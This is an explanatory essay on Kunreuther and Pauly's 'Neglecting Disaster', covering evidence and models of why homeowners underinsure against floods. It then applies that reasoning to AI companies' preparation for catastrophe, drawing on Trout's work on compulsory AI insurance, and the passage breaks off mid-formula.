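# Kunreuther and Pauly's "Neglecting Disaster" and its use to explain weak preparation for AI catastrophe

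## Why flood losses go uninsured

*Neglecting Disaster* (2004), by the economists Howard Kunreuther and Mark Pauly, examines why people don't insure against low-probability, high-loss events, even when insurance is on sale at a good price. These events are unlikely in any one year but would cost a person a large share of what he or she has. The standard example is a flooded house. Kunreuther and Pauly argue that learning how likely such an event is takes money, time and worry, and that a sensible person may not bother if the event is rare enough. The paper is about insurance, but other writers have since given similar reasons why companies, voters and governments prepare so little for a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, mostly without citing Kunreuther and Pauly. How far the explanation can be trusted for AI depends partly on how well it explains behavior around floods, where economists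 have decades of data.

### What insurance is for

The premium is the price of an insurance policy. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, and a flood would do $100,000 of damage. The expected loss is $1,000 a year. An insurer that charged $1,000 would collect enough over many such houses to pay claims, but not to pay its staff. It therefore adds a loading, which is the part of the premium above the expected loss and covers the insurer's costs and profit. If the loading makes up 30% of the premium, the owner pays about $1,430 a year.

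On average, then, the buyer loses money. People buy anyway because they are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average. Economists trace this to the usefulness, or utility, of money, which shrinks as a person gets more of it. The expected utility of an uncertain prospect is the utility of each outcome weighted by its probability. Take an owner with $150,000 in all, and let utility be the logarithm of wealth (a common textbook choice). Going without cover is worth

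0.99 × ln(150,000) + 0.01 × ln(50,000) ≈ 11.907,

which is also the utility of having about $148,360 for certain. So this owner should be willing to pay up to $1,640 a year to be rid of the risk, and a policy at $1,430 is a good buy. But the gain is small. It comes to roughly $210 a year, even though the loss at stake is $100,000, and an afternoon of phone calls and paperwork could eat up a good part of it.

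The theory fits ordinary home insurance fairly well. An early draft of the paper, Kunreuther and Pauly's *Ignoring Disaster* (2001), notes that most homeowners buy cover against fire, theft and wind at loadings of 30% or more of the premium, even when no lender requires it. Most do not buy flood or earthquake cover unless someone makes them.

### How Washington came to sell flood insurance

Two years of floods on the Mississippi prompted an Illinois company to offer the first flood insurance in the United States in 1897. The river had no serious floods in 1898, but in 1899, according to Kunreuther and Pauly, severe floods caused huge losses and washed away the company's home office. Insurers tried again in the mid-1920s, but the floods of 1927 and 1928 drove every reputable firm out of the business.

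Private companies concluded that they could not insure floods. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How 20th-Century Events Shaped the National Flood Insurance Program* (2016) explains that a single flood can hit a whole region's policyholders at once, so an insurer needs very large reserves, and that the people who buy cover are mostly those whose houses are most likely to flood. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government spent heavily on relief, and in 1968 Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP). The government sets the prices and carries the risk, while private insurers sell most of the one-year policies for a fee. The law also requires owners with federally backed mortgages to buy cover if they live in a high-risk zone, meaning land with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year.

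Lenders enforce the legal requirement to buy flood insurance badly. Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther's *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2012) reports that when a flood struck northern Vermont in 1998, 84% of the affected homeowners in flood-prone areas had no cover, although the law required 45% of them to have it. Supply was no longer the obstacle, since the government was offering cover, often below cost, but people still did not want it.

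### From the 2001 draft to the 2004 paper

Kunreuther had worked on that puzzle since the early 1970s and later helped run the risk research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Pauly, a colleague there, was best known for his work on health insurance. Their draft, dated January 29, 2001, is subtitled "Don't Sweat the Big Stuff". It gives two kinds of explanation. In one, people weigh expected utility correctly but face a search cost (the money, time and worry it takes to learn how likely a loss is and what cover costs). In the other, which draws on psychology, people do not ask about probabilities, cannot tell one tiny probability from another, or decide that a disaster will never happen to them. The draft also discusses at length the sale of flood and earthquake cover inside the ordinary home policy. It reaches the rather gloomy conclusion that "irrationality breeds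 irrationality", meaning that insurers who behave erratically after disasters give customers good reason to expect a bad deal.

The *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* published the paper in 2004 under its more sober title. The abstract puts the search cost first. Kunreuther and Pauly hypothesise that people do maximise expected utility, but that the cost of discovering the true probability creates a threshold that insurers and state regulators can help them cross. The published paper's reference list also includes work that the draft does not cite, on ambiguity (choice when the odds are unknown) and bounded rationality (choice by people with limited time and attention).

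### What homeowners do

The oldest large body of evidence is a survey that Kunreuther and six colleagues published as a book in 1978, and that Kunreuther and Slovic had summarised in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (1977). Interviewers visited 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas across the country and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California, choosing the sample so that about half had insurance. Many knew nothing about the available insurance or misunderstood its terms, and many had little idea how likely a disaster was or what it would cost them. Even those with firm views on these matters often made choices that expected utility theory would not predict.

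We would expect this sort of ignorance if learning about insurance takes time and effort. But it is weak evidence, because the causation could run the other way. People who buy a policy learn its terms as a result, and people who never wanted one have no reason to learn them.

A later study, Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), used the NFIP's own records to track take-up (the share of people exposed to a risk who buy insurance against it) through 18 years of floods serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. After allowing for geography and general trends, which communities flood in a given year is close to random, so the change in take-up after a flood can count as the flood's effect. Take-up rose to a peak 9% above its earlier level, then declined, and after nine years the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Flood insurance costs almost the same before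 and after a flood. Most communities also have decades of flood records, so one more flood should hardly change anyone's estimate of the odds.

Gallagher also found that insurance take-up rose in communities that had no flood but shared a television market with one that did. This rise was about a third as large as the rise in flooded communities. It was no larger where the two places had similar flood histories, even though news of the flood should have been most informative there.

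Nor do buyers stay. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues tracked every new NFIP policy from 2001 to 2009. Of the 841,000 that began in 2001, 73% were still in force a year later, 49% after two years and 20% after eight. The typical new policy lasted two to four years, while the typical American household stayed in one home for five or six, so house moves explain only some of the lapses. Policies lapsed about as fast inside the high-risk zones as outside them. (On that last point the evidence is mixed: Resources for the Future's *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance* reports longer retention where the risk is higher and the law requires cover.)

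Many homeowners go without flood insurance even when it is a good deal. Wagner (2022), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, matched houses to policies and claims in 20 Atlantic and Gulf Coast states from 2001 to 2017. In high-risk zones, premiums averaged about two-thirds of the insurer's expected payout, yet more than 40% of homeowners had no cover. Congress raised prices for some older houses in 2012 and 2014, which let Wagner estimate how much homeowners would pay for insurance. Only about half would pay a premium equal to the expected payout, whereas any risk-averse owner in the textbook model would.

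How good a deal flood insurance was depends heavily on whether Hurricane Katrina is counted. Without Katrina, average price and average cost are about equal in Wagner's own figures. Gallagher, using the program's rate-setting rules, describes most policies as costing 30% to 40% more than the expected damage. A homeowner could reasonably have thought flood insurance was only fairly priced. But a risk-averse person should still buy insurance at a fair price, so this only partly explains why people went without it.

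The newest counts are lower still. MoneyGeek's *Flood Insurance Coverage by State* (2026) puts the number of NFIP policies at 4.45 million on August 31, 2026, enough for 3.06% of American homes, down from 5.65 million at the end of 2010. These figures leave out private insurance, to which some owners have moved. The program covered 18% of properties in high-risk zones and 4% elsewhere, according to a 2024 Congressional Budget Office report cited in *InsurAgent* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The 18% figure is far below Wagner's, presumably in large part because Wagner studied homeowners in coastal states and the budget office counted properties nationwide. Texas lost more than 45,000 policies, about 7.2%, in the year before June 2026, as KPRC 2 reported in *Texas leads nation in flood insurance cancellations as costs rise* (2026).

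Price accounts for part of the recent fall in flood cover. A reform, Risk Rating 2.0, now ties each premium to the flood risk of the individual house. A study of the reform, reported by Carrier Management (2025), found that sales of new policies fell by 11% to 39% and the number of existing policies by 5% to 13%, with larger drops where premiums rose most. Yet Congress caps yearly increases, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) cites an official estimate that 95% of policies may not reach their full risk-based price until 2037. Many of the people now leaving are therefore giving up cover that still costs less than the risk warrants. Collier, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Household Take-up of Subsidized Insurance*, found that after an earlier price rise, about a quarter of a group of heavily subsidised owners cancelled cover that was still cheaper than a fair rate.

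### Telling the explanations apart

Disaster aid looks too small to explain why so many homeowners lack flood insurance. Economists often first suspect charity hazard, in which people take less precaution because they expect aid or a bailout, but federal grants to households after a disaster average only about $4,500. Wagner calculates that they would have to average $54,000 to account for the missing demand, well over the legal maximum of $33,000. Homeowners also seem to expect little aid. In surveys, they expect it to cover about a tenth of the damage, and in the 1978 study a large number of uninsured owners told interviewers that they expected no federal help at all. Some people surely do count on a rescue, and the National Science Foundation's *U.S. Still Plagued by Low Rates of Disaster Insurance Coverage* (1997) describes homeowners who skip insurance for that reason, but they are hard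 to find in large enough numbers to explain the low demand.

Lack of cash explains more, especially lately. The losses under Risk Rating 2.0 were worst in the poorest ZIP codes, and in a survey Kunreuther ran with co-authors, floodplain residents were willing to pay only 47% to 59% of the typical premium. Poor owners may also have little equity to protect. Someone who owes nearly the full value of the house can walk away from the mortgage after a flood and leave the bank with the damaged property. *Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand*, a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, found that take-up rose and fell with house prices through the housing boom and bust. But premiums in high-risk zones came to only about 1% of median household income in the years Wagner studied, and people buy insurance after floods, when they are hardly richer. More than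 three-quarters of owners also had enough equity that a typical flood would cost them money.

Distrust of insurers is an explanation with less direct evidence. The 2001 draft suggests that people expect to be the unlucky customer who gets overcharged, and that a sales agent who works hard to sell them a policy only confirms their suspicion. This explanation is consistent with Collier and colleagues' finding that cancellations clustered in periods of bad press about the price reform. It fits the NFIP less well because every seller of its policies must charge the government's price, though a homeowner who has never looked into this would not know it.

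People may also go uninsured because they think floods are less likely than they are. In one study, about 40% of residents in high-risk zones said they were not at all worried about flooding in the next decade. In surveys that Wagner cites, 60% to 70% of coastal homeowners put their risk below the estimates from official and independent models. But in *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks*, Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2015) surveyed more than 1,000 homeowners in New York City's flood-prone areas and found that most overestimated the chance of a flood and underestimated the damage. The survey took place in 2013, a year after Hurricane Sandy flooded an area where 80% of households had no flood insurance. People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), so the recent memory of Sandy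 may have raised these homeowners' estimates.

Gallagher's television result separates these explanations better than anything else in the field data. The dry communities had suffered no damage and received no aid, and neither their incomes nor the price of cover had changed. Some people there still bought insurance after seeing a flood on the news, so perceived risk, or simply attention to it, must matter. How much it matters is less clear, because even in the flooded towns the rise was only 9% of a low starting figure, and most people still did not buy. If one household in five had cover before the flood, fewer than 22 in 100 had it at the peak.

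Lapsed policies pose a particular difficulty for Kunreuther and Pauly. If the obstacle is the burden of finding out about the risk and the policy, an owner who has bought once has already borne most of it, and renewing takes one cheque. Wagner uses this to argue that hassle explains little of the low demand. One reply is that many first-time buyers never looked into the risk or the policy, because they bought when a mortgage lender told them to. Another is that Kunreuther and Pauly count worry as part of the burden, and an owner has to bear that again every year without a flood. NFIP records cannot settle this because they show who bought insurance but not what buyers believed or had found out, whereas an experimenter in a laboratory can tell people the odds.

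## The threshold model and its tests

If people fail to act because of the cost of finding out the odds, as in the formal model in Kunreuther and Pauly's 2001 draft, telling them the odds should change what they do. It may change nothing if they simply treat rare events as impossible.

### Three choices

In the draft's model, a homeowner has wealth W and might suffer a loss L. The owner knows how large L is but not its probability, p. Insurers know p, and for each dollar of cover they charge

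z = p(1 + λ),

where λ is the loading, here as a fraction of the expected loss. (The flood example above measured it as a share of the premium, which makes 30% a somewhat steeper charge.) To learn p and z, the owner must pay a fixed search cost, S. An owner who has paid it and then buys an amount of cover I, anywhere from zero to L, has an expected utility of

p × U(W − S − L + I − zI) + (1 − p) × U(W − S − zI).

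The first term is for a year with a flood, when the owner loses L but collects I, and the second is for a year without one. The owner pays the premium zI and the search cost S in both cases.

The owner can ignore insurance, search and then decide, or buy at once from the first available insurer, whatever it charges. To compare these options, the owner needs some initial beliefs. In the draft, the owner is assumed to have a rough range in mind for p, which may include zero, and another for the loading, and to give a weight to every combination of probability and price. Each combination has a best amount of cover, which yields an expected utility. The weighted average of those utilities, with S already deducted, is the value of searching. Searching is worthwhile only if this value is higher than the expected utility of ignoring insurance and that of buying at once.

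Hardly anyone does this arithmetic, but the model only assumes that people behave roughly as if they did. People who trust insurers needn't search at all. If competition keeps loadings modest, the premium indicates the risk, and a risk-averse person can buy at the going price without learning p. Ignoring insurance is the best choice when searching takes a lot of time or money, or when the owner suspects that cover is overpriced. This is why the draft suggests that consumer groups or state insurance commissioners publish the average loading.

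The model also assumes that the owner knows cover exists. Kunreuther and Pauly (2005), in *Insurance Decision-Making and Market Behavior*, recall that 60% of the uninsured homeowners in the 1978 survey did not know they could insure against flood or earthquake damage. Those homeowners never faced the three choices.

### A worked example

Suppose an owner has $300,000 and could lose $200,000 of it. Utility is again the logarithm of wealth, and the loading is 30% of the expected loss. For simplicity, the owner can buy only full cover or none.

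| Chance of loss per year | Premium | Most the owner would pay | Gain from cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2,600 | $3,278 | $678 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $260 | $329 | $69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $26 | $33 | $7 |

The gain shrinks almost in step with the probability, although the loss is $200,000 in every row. If looking into the risk costs $100, it is not worth doing for anything less likely than about 1 in 700. That figure is the cost-based threshold: the probability below which the gain from looking into a risk is smaller than the search cost. (An owner free to choose the amount would buy about $130,000 of cover, and the threshold would move to about 1 in 800.)

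The decision to search depends on the probability the owner believes beforehand. An owner who guesses 1 in 1,000 when the true probability is 1 in 100 will save $100 by not searching, give up $678 a year, and probably never learn of the mistake.

In the draft's model, however, buying at once involves no search cost, so an owner who was sure of the 30% loading would skip the search and collect the $69. The threshold matters only if the owner can't buy without searching or fears a bad price. Suppose that at a probability of 1 in 1,000, half the insurers charge $260 and the other half $500. Buying without searching now loses about $51 on average, because $500 is $171 more than the cover is worth to the owner. Searching finds the $260 policy and gains $69 minus the search cost. The owner should therefore search if the search cost is $30, but neither search nor buy if it is $100.

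So the cost-based explanation works only if people somewhat distrust insurers or if search cost includes the paperwork and worry of buying. The second seems more plausible for federal flood insurance, because its prices are uniform.

### Two thresholds

The draft's psychological explanation, under the heading "It Cannot Happen to Me", is that some people may have a threshold level of concern, a perceived probability below which they treat an event as impossible and ignore how bad it would be. They dismiss the event without multiplying its probability by the size of the loss.

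The cost-based threshold falls as the possible loss grows, but the threshold level of concern does not. The two are easy to confuse because both can explain why an owner does nothing. Suppose the risk is 1 in 2,000 a year. With $200,000 at stake, cover is worth only $35 to the owner in the example, so a $100 search isn't worthwhile. If the possible loss rises to $270,000, nine-tenths of the owner's wealth, cover is worth $170. The cost-based threshold drops from about 1 in 700 to about 1 in 3,400, so the owner should now look into the risk. Someone whose threshold level of concern is 1 in 1,000 will ignore it in both cases. With logarithmic utility, the cost-based threshold keeps falling towards zero as the possible loss approaches the owner's whole wealth.

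Free information should also affect the two kinds of neglect differently. If the search cost was the obstacle, telling people the odds and the price removes most of it, and they should start to insure. A person who hears "1 in 2,000" as "never" will carry on as before. (Worry spoils the contrast a little, since no experimenter can take that cost away.)

### What people do when they know the odds

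This line of research began with experiments that offered people insurance against losses from imaginary urns. In *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977) asked participants to picture drawing a ball from each of six urns, where a blue ball meant a loss. The urns ranged from one with 1 blue ball in 1,000 and a loss of 1,000 points to one with 250 blue balls in 1,000 and a loss of 4 points. The expected loss was 1 point for every urn, and so was the insurance premium. A risk-averse person should insure against all six losses and gain most from covering the 1,000-point loss, but participants bought more insurance as the loss became likelier and smaller.

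Slovic and colleagues offered two explanations. People may be risk-seeking about losses, preferring a gamble to a certain loss equal to the gamble's average loss. Or they may refuse to protect themselves against losses whose probability is below some threshold. The experimenters had told everyone what was in the urns, so any such threshold would have been the threshold level of concern.

In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (1985), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein looked back on these experiments and wrote that people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and would get nothing done if they worried about every remote threat. This is close to explaining the threshold by the time and effort it would take to consider every risk. But they also noticed that people think of insurance as an investment and like policies that pay out often, which would produce the same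 choices without any threshold.

Later experiments cast doubt on the urn result. Theil, in *To Insure or not to Insure?* (2000), describes a 1980 experiment by Hershey and Schoemaker that used similar choices, with money in place of points, and found the opposite pattern. Theil then gave 118 students in Vienna the same six probabilities, worded as losses per thousand. At a premium equal to the expected loss, 59.8% insured against the 1-in-1,000 loss and only 28.2% against the 1-in-4 loss. The pattern was much the same at higher and lower premiums. After pooling this experiment with earlier ones, Theil attributed the original finding to its unusual format of urns and points. Even so, about four in ten of the Vienna students turned down fairly priced cover against the 1-in-1,000 loss, which was the largest.

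The urn result also failed to reappear when participants insured real money. In an experiment published in 2009, nearly all the participants first earned $60 by answering quiz questions and then made 18 choices about insuring that money, one of which counted. The experimenters varied the probability of a loss but kept the expected loss and the loading constant, and participants bought more insurance against the less likely losses. The experimenters concluded that if people underinsure against catastrophes outside the laboratory, something besides the low probability must be responsible. This result seriously weakens any claim that most people have a threshold level of concern, at least at the probabilities a laboratory can use with $60 at stake. It is not evidence against the cost-based threshold, because participants did not have to seek out any information.

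Averages can hide a minority who ignore the risk completely. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. In a second experiment, McClelland and colleagues raised the loss to $40, kept the probability at 1%, and found a similar split that lasted through 50 rounds.

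The zero bids seem to reflect a threshold level of concern, since they persisted when the loss rose tenfold. But $40 is trivial compared with the value of a house, and a person might reasonably ignore an expected loss of 40 cents. Neither explanation accounts for the people who bid too much.

The split persists when the stakes are larger. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, again found that many people would pay nothing and many would pay surprisingly large amounts. More people paid nothing when they knew the exact probability than when it was vague. On the cost-based view, missing information keeps people from insuring, so supplying it should help. Here it seems to have put people off, perhaps because an exact figure showed how small the risk was. When the probability was vague, making it a thousand times higher hardly changed what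 people would pay.

Psychologists are less surprised by people who overpay for insurance, because prospect theory, the best-known rival to expected utility, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. But al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009), in *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, show that the theory's usual formulas predict too much insurance. They imply that people will insure fully against a sufficiently unlikely loss, even at a poor price and with a fixed cost. A fixed search cost therefore can't explain neglect among people who weigh small probabilities this way. Below some probability, they must stop overweighting the event and ignore it, which amounts to a threshold level of concern.

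People may also have trouble telling very small probabilities apart. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told participants about an imaginary chemical plant in New Jersey that might release a deadly substance called Syntox, and gave them the risk of dying in a car accident for comparison. Participants could not tell the difference in safety between risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. They needed fuller comparisons, with familiar risks at several points on the scale, to make sense of the numbers.

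This finding is relevant to both thresholds. People gain less from searching for a probability that means nothing to them, so the cost-based threshold rises. And if 1 in 100,000 feels the same to them as 1 in 10 million, they could easily treat both as zero. However, the participants were judging safety and were not offered insurance.

Many people don't ask for probabilities. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2001) cites an experiment on risky business decisions in which only 22% of participants sought them out. The experimenters gave another group exact probabilities, but fewer than 20% of that group used the word "probability" when they talked through their choices. These results are hard to explain as people judging that the odds were not worth the effort of looking up.

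The most encouraging result for the cost-based view comes from a later experiment by its own proponents. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2015) told participants how likely a hurricane was and what it would cost them, and said that neither would change from one period to the next. Participants had no information left to look for, and 63% behaved consistently with expected utility theory, though some may have been following another rule that led to the same choices. A sizeable number of the others bought insurance only after a loss, when they were unhappy at having gone without it, even though the odds had not changed.

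The direct test of a cost-based threshold would be to charge people different prices to learn the odds, and none of these experiments did that. They do show that some people ignore a rare loss even when they get the odds for free, and that in several experiments most people don't ignore it.

### A longer time frame

One way to get people over either threshold is to describe the risk over more years. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years (1 − 0.99²⁵). The 2001 draft suggests that a homeowner who dismisses the yearly figure may worry about the 25-year one. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had made the same argument about seat belts. A disabling injury occurs about once in 100,000 car trips, but over a driving lifetime of 40,000 trips the chance is about one in three, and people who considered the lifetime figure were more in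 favour of wearing a seat belt.

Under the cost-based threshold, taking a longer view can change whether a search is worthwhile as well as how large the risk seems. In the worked example, cover against a 1-in-10,000 risk was worth $7 a year, far less than the $100 search. But if one search lasts 25 years, the total gain is about $174, ignoring interest, which exceeds the cost of the search. The cost-based threshold falls to about 1 in 17,000. This makes it harder to attribute neglect to search costs, unless people forget what they learned, expect it to go out of date, or think one year at a time.

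Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested the longer time frame with real payoffs. In each of 15 rounds, 1,076 participants chose between losing 45 cents for certain and a 1% chance of losing $45. Half of them saw the risk as 1% per play and half as a 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 plays. To keep the stakes affordable, the experimenters paid out on the choices of only about one participant in 100. In the first round, about 58% of those who saw the 1% figure took the certain loss, and the share was 11.7 percentage points higher among those who saw the 26% figure. When Chaudhry and colleagues presented the choice as flood insurance to another 2,076 people, the difference was 15.2 points.

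Search costs can't explain the difference between the two groups, because both were given the odds and the two figures describe the same risk. A threshold level of concern can explain it. But well over half of the participants who saw only the 1% figure protected themselves, so at that probability only a minority can have failed to act because the risk fell below their threshold.

The effect was smaller among residents of flood-prone areas, who bought cover 72% of the time in the first round when shown the yearly figure and only 5.7 percentage points more often when shown the 30-year figure. The advantage generally lasted through all the rounds, but for these residents it disappeared in the round right after a flood. People also respond less to a given probability when it is spread over more years, so a very long period, such as 200 years, would probably not be a good way to sell insurance.

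### Several risks in one policy

The draft's other remedy for buyers is to bundle several risks into one policy. If the owner in the worked example faces ten separate hazards, each with a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing the $200,000 loss, insurance against any one of them is worth about $14 a year, too little to justify a $100 search. A single policy against all ten covers a combined risk of about 1 in 500, is worth about $138 a year, and takes only one search. The combined probability may also exceed the owner's threshold of concern. Bundling should therefore work whether search costs or a threshold of concern keeps people from buying, and it is easier for buyers than learning about cumulative probability.

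The draft adds that people will pay extra to feel completely safe. In a survey by Viscusi and Magat, respondents would pay about $2 more for an insect spray that halved the risk of poisoning and $8 more for one that removed it. A policy covering every hazard to the house might have a similar appeal. But the same preference can also favor a narrow policy, because one that covers only fire can look like complete protection if the seller talks only about fire. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found a similar effect with an imaginary vaccine. When they described it as fully effective against one of two equally common strains of a disease, 57% of students said they would take it, compared with 40% when they described it as protecting half the people who received it, although the overall reduction in risk was the same.

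American home insurance offers a partial precedent for bundling. In the 1930s, insurers began selling an "extended coverage" policy that added hazards such as tornadoes, explosions, riots and hail to ordinary fire insurance. Few people bought it until a hurricane struck New England in 1938. Many homeowners then wanted it, many banks required it for a mortgage, and it eventually became part of the standard home policy. Because the hurricane and the banks' requirement also increased uptake, it is impossible to say how much bundling contributed by itself. Floods and earthquakes stayed outside the standard policy, mainly because insurers feared that a single disaster could bankrupt them.

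## AI developers and the risks they leave uncovered

Cristian Trout's law article *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is the most direct application of *Neglecting Disaster* to AI. Trout argues that the companies building the most capable AI models neglect catastrophe much as homeowners neglect floods, and that the law should make them insure against it. Trout has an interest in that conclusion as an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, although the company did not fund the research.

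Trout argues that people buy too little insurance against rare, severe losses because of biases that managers share. Those who underinsure against a catastrophe also do too little to prevent it. AI companies are especially prone to both mistakes because they are young, have optimistic founders and, when Trout wrote, had never had a major accident. Compulsory insurance would bring in insurers, who assess such risks for a living and would insist on precautions.

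Trout cites Kunreuther and Pauly in a footnote as evidence that people underinsure, but does not adopt their search-cost explanation. Trout instead calls underinsurance irrational and attributes it to psychological causes, including one close to the threshold level of concern.

Search costs would be a poor excuse for a large AI company. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025. If the company had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of losing all of that, the expected loss would be $30 million a year, enough to employ many people to study the risk. They might not find out much, however, because nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, unlike the flood risk in Kunreuther and Pauly's model.

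### From homeowners to companies

Trout extends the argument from people to firms by citing *Mastering Catastrophic Risk*, a 2018 book by Kunreuther and Michael Useem, as confirmation that managers share these biases. Trout also takes from the book the qualification that older firms in industries that have already seen catastrophes handle rare risks better. Most other research covers only consumers or does not separate them from firms.

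Purchasing figures suggest that companies insure against catastrophe better than homeowners do. In one comparison, a 10% rise in price cut companies' purchases of terrorism cover by 2.42% and of ordinary property cover by 2.91%. Homeowners do the reverse, giving up hurricane cover more readily than fire cover when prices rise. Managers may be protecting their careers, since a small loss rarely gets anyone fired and a huge uninsured one might. But the difference is small, and a company can be insensitive to price and still buy too little. American managers have also been well aware of the risk of terrorism since 2001.

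Trout finds better evidence of neglect among firms in the history of nuclear power. In 1975 Congress made all American nuclear operators share the cost of a large accident at any one plant, which gave each of them a financial reason to police the others. According to Trout, they created no effective body for doing so until after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, much like homeowners who buy flood insurance after a flood. The comparison is imperfect because the accident also brought public anger and stricter regulators, which changed the consequences of carelessness.

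Going without insurance is also weaker evidence of neglect for a company than for a homeowner. A homeowner usually has one house and can't spread the risk. Shareholders can put their money into many companies, so economists often treat firms as roughly risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome. A risk-neutral firm that knew the odds perfectly would turn down any policy that cost more than its expected payout, unless it wanted the insurer's other services. Many large companies insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent.

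### From insurance to prevention

Even if AI companies underinsure, they might still be careful. Economists usually worry that insurance makes people take less care, a problem called moral hazard. If moral hazard were the only link between insurance and care, uninsured people would take more care than insured people.

Trout cites work by Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2019), among others, showing that people who buy more insurance against natural disasters generally also take more precautions, probably because worried and risk-averse people do both. This supports Trout's inference from underinsurance to carelessness, at least for individuals. It also creates a difficulty for compulsory insurance. If worry makes people careful, forcing someone who isn't worried to buy a policy will not make that person careful, and the insurer will have to encourage precautions through prices and conditions.

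Some evidence from pollution insurance suggests that insurers can do this with firms. Insurance seems to have reduced the harm from severe releases, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but with small, frequent releases it seems to have helped only a little or made firms more careless. Trout attributes the difference to insurers making more effort when a single claim could be very large. But leaking tanks are a familiar hazard, and insurers have plenty of past claims to learn from.

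A homeowner who ignores a flood risk may lose their own house, but a developer whose model helped someone release a pathogen would mostly harm strangers. The developer's financial incentive to prevent this comes mainly from the threat of lawsuits. Developers might therefore take too little care even if they judged the odds perfectly.

### Leaders who warn and keep building

Trout's evidence that AI founders are overconfident comes from general research on entrepreneurs, who tend to be more optimistic and more tolerant of risk than other people. Competition may also select for overconfidence, because the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. When accidents are rare, that company has little chance to discover its mistake.

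Yet several of these leaders often talk about catastrophe. Trout cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%. Trout thinks they are sincere. If so, neither kind of threshold can explain their conduct, because someone who thinks the chance is at least one in ten is not treating the event as impossible and has strong reason to look into it.

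Events in autumn 2026 make it even harder to believe that Anthropic neglects the risk of catastrophe. The company delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for compulsory risk assessments and outside testing but opposed a general pause. Anthropic also warned in its filing for a stock-market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Companies have to disclose serious risks to investors, so the filing reveals little about how worried anyone is, but it shows that the company had considered the possibility.

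The one psychological explanation that remains is optimism, by which Trout means judging the average risk correctly while believing that one's own is lower. A leader might think that AI is very dangerous in general but safer in his or her own hands, and so both warn about it and keep building it. Telling the leader the average odds would not correct this mistake, because it is about the leader's own risk.

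Competition explains the same behavior without any mistake. A company that slows down alone may simply hand the lead to a less careful rival, so a frightened leader can still decide to press on. We would expect such a leader to ask for rules that bind everyone, as Amodei did. (A company that hoped regulation would hurt its competitors might ask for the same thing.)

Trout gives competition far more space than psychology. Work that stops a chatbot from making things up improves the product, so companies have good reason to fund it. Work on rare catastrophes wins few customers, and rivals can use the results for free. An accident at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, which tempts each to let the others pay for safety. As signs of neglect, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control future superhuman systems,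 and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence suggests that companies underinvest in safety, but it doesn't show whether the cause is neglect or competition.

Trout has changed position on another explanation, limited liability. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) treated it as the core of the problem, because a company can't pay more than it has and so has little financial reason to care about harm beyond that point. In the 2025 article, Trout was surprised to conclude that this is not the main problem for the largest developers. Trout took $20 billion as the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay that much, though many start-ups could not. Trout also doubts that Altman or Elon Musk would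 act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident.

But the $20 billion figure measures what insurers can pay, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at roughly $16 trillion. A company worth $300 billion that did that much damage could pay for less than 2% of it. Limited liability therefore remains a strong explanation for weak preparation for the worst disasters, and it applies even to people who know the odds exactly.

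That 2026 summary lists five reasons why AI companies take too little care, the last of which is the neglect of rare, severe risks. Compulsory insurance could still be justified even if AI leaders did not neglect such risks.

### What insurers will cover

Homeowners could buy flood insurance and mostly didn't, but a developer that wants catastrophe cover may find nobody willing to sell it. Kunreuther and Pauly's 2001 draft explains why insurers hold back. In the simplest economic model, an insurer sells any policy that makes money on average. Kunreuther and Pauly think that real insurers follow a "safety first" rule, an idea they credit to a 1973 paper by James Stone. The insurer seeks as much profit as it can get while keeping

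Probability (surplus + premiums − losses < 0) ≤ α*,

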